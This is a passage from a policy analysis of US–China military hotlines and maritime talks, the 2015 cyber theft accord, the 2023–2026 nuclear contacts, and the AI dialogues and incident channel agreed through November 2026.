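Accidents at sea did not cause the longest interruptions in military contact. In January 2010 the Obama administration announced a $6.4 billion arms sale to Taiwan. China suspended military exchanges and later declined a visit from the US defence secretary, Robert Gates. It had reacted in much the same way to an arms sale in October 2008.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China held large exercises around the island and cancelled three sets of military talks: those between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks, and the MMCA meetings. This stopped the talks on avoiding accidents when accidents were more likely than usual. The MMCA meetings had continued through the pandemic, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) had announced a three-day video session eight months earlier.

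| Trigger | What stopped | When talks resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Collision near Hainan, April 2001 | The United States cut most military contacts | Special maritime meeting, September 2001 |
| Taiwan arms sale, October 2008 | China cancelled visits and exchanges | Defence policy talks, February 2009 |
| Taiwan arms sale, January 2010 | China suspended exchanges | Maritime talks, October 2010 |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China cancelled three sets of talks | Defence policy talks, January 2024; maritime talks, April 2024 |

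The three Chinese suspensions lasted about four, nine and seventeen months. If regular talks become a habit that is hard to break, the later suspensions should have been shorter. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the Speaker's visit may have offended Beijing more than an arms sale did, but these cases show no sign of a strengthening habit.

Some contact continued after Pelosi's visit, and the two defence ministers met in Cambodia in November 2022. On 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with the Chinese minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The telephone link and its crisis annex had been in place for years, but neither required Wei to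 take the call.

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restart high-level military talks when they met in California in November 2023. According to Teng and Abbugao (2024), these included a channel between the head of US Indo-Pacific Command and the Chinese commanders responsible for operations near Taiwan and Japan and in the South China Sea. Austin and the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, spoke by phone in April 2024 and met in Singapore at the end of May.

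Meetings between Chinese defense minister Dong Jun and US defense secretary Lloyd Austin stopped again within months, when Dong declined to see Austin in November 2024. It was the first such breakdown in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). This time lower-level talks continued, and the two militaries held their annual maritime meeting the same month.

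The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* describes a similar pattern in earlier years. Contacts were close in 1997, 1998 and 2000, and suffered after NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the 2001 collision. Good relations seem to have led the two governments to hold talks and sometimes sign agreements, but the agreements did not keep the talks going when relations worsened.

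### The rise and fall in dangerous intercepts

Fighter pilots routinely fly out to identify foreign military aircraft near their country. Such an intercept is dangerous only if the pilot does something like fly too close, cut across the other plane's path or release flares in front of it. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese pilots had carried out more than 180 risky or coercive intercepts of American aircraft in the previous two years. That was more than in the decade before. A week after the announcement, a Chinese fighter flew within ten feet of an American B-52 bomber at night.

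The count depends on what the Pentagon judges risky and on how often American planes fly near China. The South China Sea Probing Initiative, a research group in Beijing, has counted roughly 1,000 American reconnaissance flights a year over that sea alone, so even in the worst period, most flights probably passed without a dangerous encounter.

American officials reported a sharp drop in risky intercepts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. They described the drop in general terms, so its size is less certain than the earlier total.

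China accepted the rules for pilots in 2015. Its pilots broke them repeatedly from 2021 to 2023, and then most of the violations stopped. The rules did not change, so they can't explain either the rise or the fall in violations. The violations most likely fell because China's leaders decided to improve relations with Washington. Beijing had not become more careful with every country, since Chinese coastguard ships were still ramming Philippine vessels and firing water cannon at them during 2024.

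The rules may still have helped a little. Once Xi wanted fewer incidents, Chinese commanders already had an agreed description of safe flying. The drop in incidents also showed Washington that Beijing can restrain its pilots when it chooses to, though this is evidence of control more than of trustworthiness. If reckless individuals had been responsible for the dangerous flying of the previous two years, it would have been harder to stop so quickly, so the drop also makes those violations look more deliberate.

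### Why Beijing breaks off contact

American officials tend to think that Beijing uses military talks as leverage. Washington wants the talks more, so China can punish it by cancelling them and reward it by agreeing to resume. Kurt Campbell, Biden's former deputy secretary of state, said in October 2025 that China had resisted even basic rules of the road, according to The Watch, a magazine of US Northern Command. In 2021 Campbell had complained that the hotlines rang for hours in empty rooms the few times Americans tried them. Some Americans suspect that Beijing prefers encounters to stay dangerous, because fear of an accident might keep American ships and planes away.

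Many Chinese scholars see the rules as part of the problem. American planes fly along China's coast far more often than Chinese planes fly along America's, so rules for safe intercepts mostly restrain Chinese pilots. The rules also imply that American surveillance is legitimate as long as everybody flies carefully. Chinese critics have compared them to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said that countries should avoid accidents by keeping their ships and aircraft away from other countries' waters. Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025) reports that a Chinese destroyer had crossed the path of an American one that month, and that Beijing accused the United States of "provoking risk" by sending ships near China's shores.

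The second part of the Chinese argument is that communication depends on political respect. On this view, it makes no sense to discuss safety with a government that is arming Taiwan or, in Li's case, has imposed sanctions on the minister it wants to meet. Official Chinese statements often use the language of respect. The first item on the list that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in September 2026 calls for relations based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". China's navy described the maritime talks of November 2025 as "based on equality and respect", according to Daily Tribune's *China, U.S. meet as tensions simmer* (2025).

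Leverage and respect are hard to tell apart as explanations because both predict that China will stop talking when Washington does something it dislikes. China's objection to surveillance is easier to test. China accepted the 2014 and 2015 rules of conduct, whereas it would have refused to sign any if this objection were decisive. American flights near its coast also continued throughout the periods when China was willing to talk, and the talks usually ended because of Taiwan.

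The United States, like China, has used military contacts to express displeasure. After the 2001 collision, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, cut most contacts and had officials approve the rest case by case. In 2018 the United States withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in protest at its military build-up in the South China Sea.

The channels work when both governments want to talk. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol. Li took both calls, which offered China valuable reassurance. Austin's call about the balloon would mainly have offered an American explanation for something China was angry about.

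China gains more by cancelling a meeting with the Americans than India or Pakistan would by withholding a list of nuclear sites, because China loses almost nothing and American officials are visibly bothered. Officials who publicly plead for open lines of communication also risk looking too eager, as Schelling warned.

The gap between US and Chinese interest in these agreements may narrow. Like the Soviet Union in 1972, China now has spy ships to protect. It sent one to watch an American-led exercise off Hawaii in 2014, and its navy sails much farther from home than it did in 1998. As Chinese crews come to depend more on the restraint of foreign crews, Beijing has more reason to keep the rules in force.

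### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Military communication was limited in the months after President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to a Washington think tank cited by Al Jazeera. Around the start of November that year, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met his Chinese counterpart, Dong, in Malaysia, and they agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. The two countries already had a forum for incidents at sea, dating from 1998, and a telephone link, dating from 2008. The agreement to add more channels suggests that neither side relied much on the existing ones.

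Regular talks followed, starting with a discussion of maritime safety between the two militaries in Hawaii later in November. At their 19th annual defence policy talks in December, the American delegate asked for a wider range of communication, according to the *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* from the U.S. Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, revived from an earlier era). That same week, the United States announced about $11 billion of arms for Taiwan, considerably more than the sale that had led to the 2010 suspension. The maritime talks still resumed on schedule in May 2026.

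In July, Alvaro Smith, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, told guests at the Chinese embassy in Washington that communication was "stronger than it has been in years". Robson (2026) reports in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, welcomed the improvement at the same event but listed four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. Robson also quotes Paul Buchanan, a security analyst who thinks American toughness in the trade war made cooperation possible. If Buchanan is right, American pressure contributed more to the recovery than earlier agreements between the two militaries did.

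When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications and to set up the AI incident channel. The militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The Chinese announcement contained few details. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level talks showed that the two countries were trying to make their new stability less dependent on their leaders.

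A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The delegates discussed additional channels and agreed that practical measures were important, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The group is supposed to meet every year. It first met in October 2020, but the November session was only its fourth, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026).

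Progress on the memorandum has been slow. According to the Russian magazine Profile, the South China Morning Post reported in mid-November that negotiators hoped to finish the memorandum before the Shenzhen summit but that disagreements inside the American administration were delaying it. If so, Beijing's reluctance was not the only obstacle. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but neither government had announced a signed memorandum by early December.

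The maritime talks took place in Shanghai the same week. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the delegates reviewed the past year's compliance with the encounter rules and chose topics for 2027. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the newspaper that the two militaries should keep refining their rules, so not everyone in China shares the objection to rules of conduct.

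This timetable is fuller than the two militaries managed in 2022 or 2023, and it has continued despite one large arms sale to Taiwan. It has not yet faced a crisis like Pelosi's visit or the 2001 collision. The Chinese navy said the Shanghai meeting was meant to implement what the two leaders had agreed, which implies that such meetings could stop if relations between the leaders broke down.

### Whether any agreement led to a costlier one

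The 2014 encounter rules are the best candidate for a case where a narrow US–China military agreement led to a more demanding one. They required more of each military than the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) did, because a captain who follows them has to give up some ways of intimidating the other side. Delegates review compliance with the rules at the MMCA's annual meetings, and having an existing forum with admirals from both sides probably made the rules easier to administer.

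The MMCA is less likely to have produced the rules. Xi proposed that the two militaries work on notification and rules of behaviour when he met Obama in 2013. That December, an American cruiser had to manoeuvre sharply to avoid a Chinese ship, and the following August a Chinese fighter flew within about ten metres of an American patrol plane and rolled over it. A new leader's initiative and a series of dangerous encounters could have led to the rules without the 16 years of maritime talks, which had failed to produce any.

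The extension from ships to aircraft in 2015 is the most direct link, because the two governments added the new rules as an annex to the old memorandum. But that memorandum's title already referred to air encounters, so the annex completed a task they had set themselves less than a year earlier.

The series stalled after that. The notification memorandum was meant to gain more annexes, and the Obama administration's priority was one on ballistic missile launches, but the two governments never agreed on it. China warned the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, although no agreement between them required this. Since 2015 the two militaries have mostly added or restored ways of talking, such as the crisis working group and the calls between regional commanders. None of their agreements limits the number or type of weapons either side may have,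 or lets one side inspect the other's forces.

The promised memorandum could still be an advance if it made it harder for either side to cut off communication, a tactic Beijing has used repeatedly and Washington at least once. It could require each side to answer an urgent call within an hour, or to keep the maritime talks going during a dispute over Taiwan. Each side could see for itself whether the other complied. A government that planned to cut off communication in the next crisis would have good reason to refuse such a clause, so accepting one and honouring it under pressure would reveal more about a government's intentions than another year of scheduled meetings.

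## The 2015 US–China cyber theft accord and the 2023–2024 nuclear talks

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal secrets for domestic firms. This is the closest precedent for a narrow US–China deal about software. Chinese hacking of American companies fell sharply around the time of the accord, but within a few years American officials said China was breaking it, and no broader cyber agreement followed. The nuclear talks that began in November 2023 achieved even less, because China called them off after one round.

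### What Obama and Xi agreed

According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give their companies a competitive advantage. They also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with cybercrime. Ministers would meet twice a year to review those responses, with a hotline for urgent cases. A separate group of senior experts would discuss how states should behave in cyberspace.

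The accord still allowed spying for national security. Hackers whom American officials traced to China had recently taken the files of 22 million people from the US government's personnel office. But James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that this was intelligence collection, which the United States does too (Sanger, 2015, *US and China seek arms deal for cyberspace*).

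The accord required much more of China than of the United States. Obama said the US government did not hack for commercial gain, so Washington gave up nothing it admitted to doing. If the American accusations were right, Beijing was giving up a valuable source of technology. In Downs and his co-authors' terms, the accord was shallow for the United States and fairly deep for China.

### The threat of sanctions

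The two governments set up a cyber working group in 2013. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended the group in protest. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers, and by the end of August newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals.

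Sanger reports that Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, hinted at sanctions on a visit to Beijing that month. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. A senior Communist Party official, Meng Jianzhu, came to Washington to negotiate, and the presidents announced the accord on 25 September.

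Standing beside Xi, Obama asked "are words followed by actions?" and said that he would still use sanctions against hackers, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). The continued threat of sanctions makes China's compliance weaker evidence of good faith, because even an untrustworthy government might comply to avoid them.

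### How far hacking fell

The best public data come from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, reviewed 72 hacking groups that it suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests. Using data going back to early 2013 from its break-in investigations, client monitoring service and security products, it counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations.

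| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant, a company FireEye later bought, accuses a Chinese army unit of years of corporate theft |
| April 2014 | FireEye's data show more than 70 active intrusions |
| May 2014 | The United States charges five Chinese officers |
| Mid-2014 | Intrusions begin to fall |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the accord |
| December 2015 | Xi moves military hackers into a new Strategic Support Force |
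| May 2016 | FireEye's data show fewer than five active intrusions |

FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives the monthly figures for 2014 and 2016. The figure for May 2016 is probably too low, because FireEye could count only detected break-ins and published in June, when some of May's may still have been undetected. The theft from the personnel office, for example, went undetected for about a year. But late detection can't explain a decline that had begun two years earlier.

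FireEye had little commercial reason to exaggerate the fall in Chinese hacking. Later in 2016 it cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from about $800 million to about $720 million. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* links this to that fall.

It is harder to tell whether the remaining intrusions broke the accord, because that depended on the hackers' purpose. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group broke into an American technology company and collected data about navigation software. Both the Chinese military and a Chinese company could use such data, but only theft for the company's benefit would have violated the pledge.

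### Accord, military reform or American pressure

Chinese hacking started to fall more than a year before the accord, so something else must have started the decline. FireEye suggests that the causes were Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from the US government. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, reports that American intelligence officials largely agreed that the change was part of Xi's effort to control the military.

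Military reform only partly fits the timing of the decline in hacking. Xi had been cracking down since 2012 on officials who used state resources for their own ends, which could have stopped army hackers from stealing secrets on the side. But China created the Strategic Support Force on the last day of 2015, when intrusions had been falling for well over a year. The decline began just after the criminal charges of May 2014 and China's suspension of the cyber working group, so hacking first fell while the two governments had less official contact about it.

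The accord may still have made the decline larger or longer. *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (Reuters, 2016) reported that in June 2016 security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. Kurt Baumgartner of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, told Reuters that groups using Chinese-language tools had meanwhile become more active against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. One seemed to have switched from American energy companies to Russian government targets. American pressure, with or without the accord, explains why hackers would spare the United States in particular better than military reform alone does.

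American officials said that Chinese hacking for commercial gain later increased again. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the accord's limits, although he thought hacking had fallen at first. The next month the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer networks. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security said they were concerned that the break-ins violated Xi's promise. China denied the charges.

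According to the indictment, that campaign had begun by 2014, so it ran throughout the decline in FireEye's count. One break-in at a company that manages networks can give hackers access to dozens of its clients. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have been a shift from many clumsy intrusions by soldiers to fewer, more skilful ones by spies.

By the time of these accusations, the threat of sanctions had also become a weaker deterrent. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly because of technology theft, so China was already being penalized and had less to gain by refraining from cyber theft.

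### Why no broader cyber agreement followed

The two governments discussed a broader agreement before the accord. Sanger reported on the eve of Xi's visit that they were negotiating a promise that neither would be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, including power stations and hospitals. Obama's officials compared their effort to the 1963 test ban. But the two presidents only welcomed a recent report by experts at the United Nations, which said that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure.

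The law professor Jack Goldsmith had predicted this in *Don't Get Too Excited About A US-China Arms Control Agreement for Cyber* (2015), for two main reasons. First, a banned attack is hard to define. Governments hide code in foreign networks both to spy and to prepare attacks, and it is often impossible to tell which purpose the code serves until someone triggers it, so a serious ban on attacks would have to restrict spying too. Second, compliance is hard to verify, since neither country would let the other inspect its hacking units, and attackers can disguise where they are.

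The theft accord avoided some of these difficulties. Victims could find intruders in their own networks, and security companies had a business reason to look for them, so Washington could roughly check compliance without inspectors. An agreement to limit the training of AI models would be harder to check this way, because training happens inside the other country's data centres and has no victim to report it.

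The United States also had more to lose from a broader agreement. It was spending billions of dollars on cyber weapons and had already used them against an Iranian nuclear plant. American officers wanted to keep placing hidden code in foreign networks in peacetime, and the Chinese were doing the same in American ones.

The ministers' meetings made some progress. At the first, in December 2015, they agreed on guidelines for requesting help, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). A year later they welcomed the launch of the hotline and planned to share malware samples and help each other when incidents affected critical infrastructure, according to the department's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). This cooperation resembles the spillover that Haas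 described, but it covered only crime and defence, and neither government accepted new limits on its own hackers. The ministers also recommended meeting once a year, although the presidents had promised two meetings a year.

The Trump administration replaced these meetings in October 2017 with a new dialogue, which met only once, when both sides repeated the pledge against cyber theft. The senior experts, whose subject was closest to arms control, also seem to have met only once, in May 2016. Relations were still fairly good then, so the later trade war can't be the only reason their work stalled.

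The pledge spread to other countries. Britain agreed a similar one with China in October 2015, the G20 group of large economies adopted the principle that November, and Australia and Canada followed in 2017. None of these versions was more demanding than the original. Meanwhile, the danger that the broader agreement would have addressed grew. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into American energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a conflict, and had kept their access for at least five years in some cases. China denied this too.

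The 2015 accord suggests that a narrow AI agreement could change behaviour for a time without leading to broader ones, though this still needs testing. Even the temporary change in cyber theft probably owed more to threatened penalties than to the accord itself. If an AI agreement seems to work, researchers should check whether the behaviour changed before it was signed, and whether the change lasts after any threat of penalties ends.

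### One round of nuclear talks

American and Chinese officials met on 6 November 2023 for their first nuclear arms control talks in five years. The meeting was part of an effort to ease mistrust before a summit between Biden and Xi, according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The Americans wanted China to be more open about its growing arsenal and proposed ways to reduce risks. In January 2024 a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to the proposals.

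On 17 July China announced that it would hold off on a second round of talks. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) quotes the foreign ministry as saying that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere". According to Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024), the United States had approved four arms packages since the November meeting, worth about $1 billion in total. Congress had also provided $2 billion to finance Taiwanese arms purchases.

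US arms sales to Taiwan probably don't fully explain the suspension, because the military talks that had resumed that spring continued. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, suggests that Chinese leaders were also disappointed by the results of official and unofficial arms control talks. In the month of the suspension, China proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, which the United States has long refused to do. China also has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it has more to lose by revealing where they are. The Soviet Union had similar reasons for rejecting a missile freeze in 1964.

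The State Department complained that China was following Russia in making arms control depend on other disputes, according to AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024). Washington had done the same when it broke off nuclear dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. Biden and Xi made the human-control affirmation four months after China suspended the nuclear talks, so at least that statement did not need a working nuclear dialogue.

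### Nuclear contacts in 2026

The two countries have not held another formal round. Officials met quietly during 2026, mainly to discuss China's arsenal and an American accusation that China had carried out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). CNN reported in October that they had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. Its source said China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), but senior Chinese officials denied proposing the visits.

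Such visits would be a much larger step than anything known from the 2023 talks. If CNN's source is right, the idea came up in a dispute over one alleged test, after the more general dialogue had failed. That would be some evidence that governments can consider a demanding measure without first agreeing to easier ones.

On 19 November Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The promise is one sentence in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), with no timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The leaders also repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".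 Russia had said the same with the other recognised nuclear powers in January 2022, shortly before it invaded Ukraine.

Xi's published remarks gave one possible sign of movement. As the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes, they omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks. But Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for an end to their build-up, so they may have made the same demand in private.

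The nuclear talks suggest a second hypothesis, that a dialogue linked to other disputes stops when those disputes worsen, but the record since then is mixed. The Taiwan arms sale of December 2025 was worth roughly ten times as much as the packages that China had blamed for the 2024 suspension, yet the quiet nuclear contacts still took place. Beijing seems to decide case by case which talks to suspend, and it gave up the nuclear ones when it saw little to gain from them. The next large arms sale to Taiwan will help show how much China values its new dialogues on AI and nuclear risks, especially if China suspends one and keeps the other.

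## US–China AI agreements from 2023 to November 2026

American and Chinese presidents have agreed on something to do with AI at five of their meetings since November 2023. Their officials also held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 and in New York in 2026.

| Date | Place | What the two governments agreed about AI | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | To hold government talks on AI risks | Both |
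| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Nothing specific | Both, in separate statements |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | That humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | To hold a government dialogue on AI | China formally, American officials in interviews |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | To set up a dialogue and the incident channel | Both, in different words |
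| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | That humans should take part in military decisions involving AI | The US Treasury Secretary |

US–China AI agreements have covered a wider range of subjects since 2023, but they have not become steadily firmer. Both governments published the Lima affirmation, while the Shenzhen understanding is known only from one American official's description.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

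When Biden and Xi met in Woodside, they agreed only that their governments would talk about the risks of AI. Newspapers had predicted that they would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command.

The two delegations came to Geneva six months later with different aims. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's, with support from science, planning, internet and industry agencies, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. In the newsletter's view, Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as the two countries had used climate talks. According to the Carnegie Endowment account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most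 extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls.

Both sides called the meeting constructive, but they announced no joint project. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to lead in making international rules for AI, but the United States did not endorse that idea.

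In August 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing for talks with China's top diplomat, Wang Yi. According to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, the Chinese press release indicated that the two governments would hold a second round of talks on AI. They never held it, although Biden had almost five months left in office.

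In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. The affirmation required nothing new of the United States, whose published nuclear policy had kept humans in such decisions since 2022. Xi's public commitment was new for China, but outsiders could not verify it.

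AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the Geneva meeting with producing the affirmation. The White House's statement from Lima partly supports this, because it describes the leaders' views on AI as building on that dialogue and on two UN resolutions both countries had sponsored. But the newspaper predictions before Woodside suggest that a nuclear pledge was under discussion before the dialogue existed. The Geneva talks were probably not the source of the idea, though they may have helped officials settle on the wording.

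### The gap in 2025

The Geneva dialogue lapsed when Trump returned to office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this happened mainly because generalists from the State Department and the White House had run it, without agencies that had both the technical skill and the authority to deal with advanced AI models. This is hard to reconcile with Carnegie's account that American technical experts attended, unless they were not in charge. The change of president doesn't fully explain the lapse either, since the second round had already failed to take place under Biden.

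In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. China had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation two months earlier. According to Geopolitechs, contacts between Washington and Beijing on AI during this period centred on chips and computing power. When Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025, Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation, but their governments did not hold talks on it for almost another 11 months.

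The gap shows that the Woodside, Geneva and Lima meetings had left a new administration little to use. It is weaker evidence about whether talks can become routine, because officials had met only once.

### The Beijing summit and two agreements that never existed

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On the 19th, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that Washington issued no similar statement in the days that followed. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to put them up while the two countries were competing. Bessent was keener, promising a protocol on best practices and saying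 the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

Guo mentioned no AI safety pact from this summit, and the technology news site TNW reported at the time that "the signed text everyone was watching for did not arrive". Some websites nevertheless say that a pact was signed.

Others describe a framework agreed in Geneva in June 2026, but this is almost certainly wrong too. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the September talks would be the first on AI under Trump. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote on 3 September that the last official dialogue had been in May 2024. Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua's security studies centre, would probably have known about a round in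 June. The error may come from Bessent's statement in May 2026 that talks could start within four to eight weeks, or from confusion with the 2024 Geneva meeting.

### Two versions of the September accord

The first official exchange on AI under Trump was part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and mentions AI in one sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry then called the talks the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry thus presented them as a new start rather than a second round after the Geneva meeting, though it didn't deny that the earlier meeting took place.

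Xi then travelled to Washington for a visit that *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes as short on breakthroughs. When it ended, the two governments published separate versions of what they had agreed on AI. The US version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

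| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than people, but the White House uses it for AI in general. The wording therefore doesn't seem to change what the accord covers.

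The US and Chinese accounts of their agreement to hold an AI dialogue differ on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "AI" throughout. Given this discrepancy, one government's account of a more important agreement would also need confirmation from the other.

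### Who would answer the incident channel

Bessent has said that the channel should let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its AI models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements don't explain who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report or what the other should do after an alert. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?") adds that Bessent leads for the United States but that China had not clearly named anyone to answer the hotline.

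Neither country has an obvious choice to staff the dialogue. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know most about testing AI models have little power and the powerful agencies know little about testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience of testing advanced models for risks, but it can't order a company to do anything. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director after four days. The Treasury, which leads the dialogue, has authority from the president but a small staff and no tradition of working on AI. In China, at least seven ministries and agencies have some claim to the subject, but the country has no evaluator with clear authority.

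An alert would be of little use if the official receiving it could not tell whether an unusual burst of activity in a power grid came from a faulty AI agent or a deliberate attack. Officials would also need a way to get information from private companies, which run most of the advanced models.

Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted more than a telephone line. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss") that time had been short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. It cited a person involved in the talks. One problem was how to define a major risk and a serious loss of control. Another was which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what would happen if it failed to.

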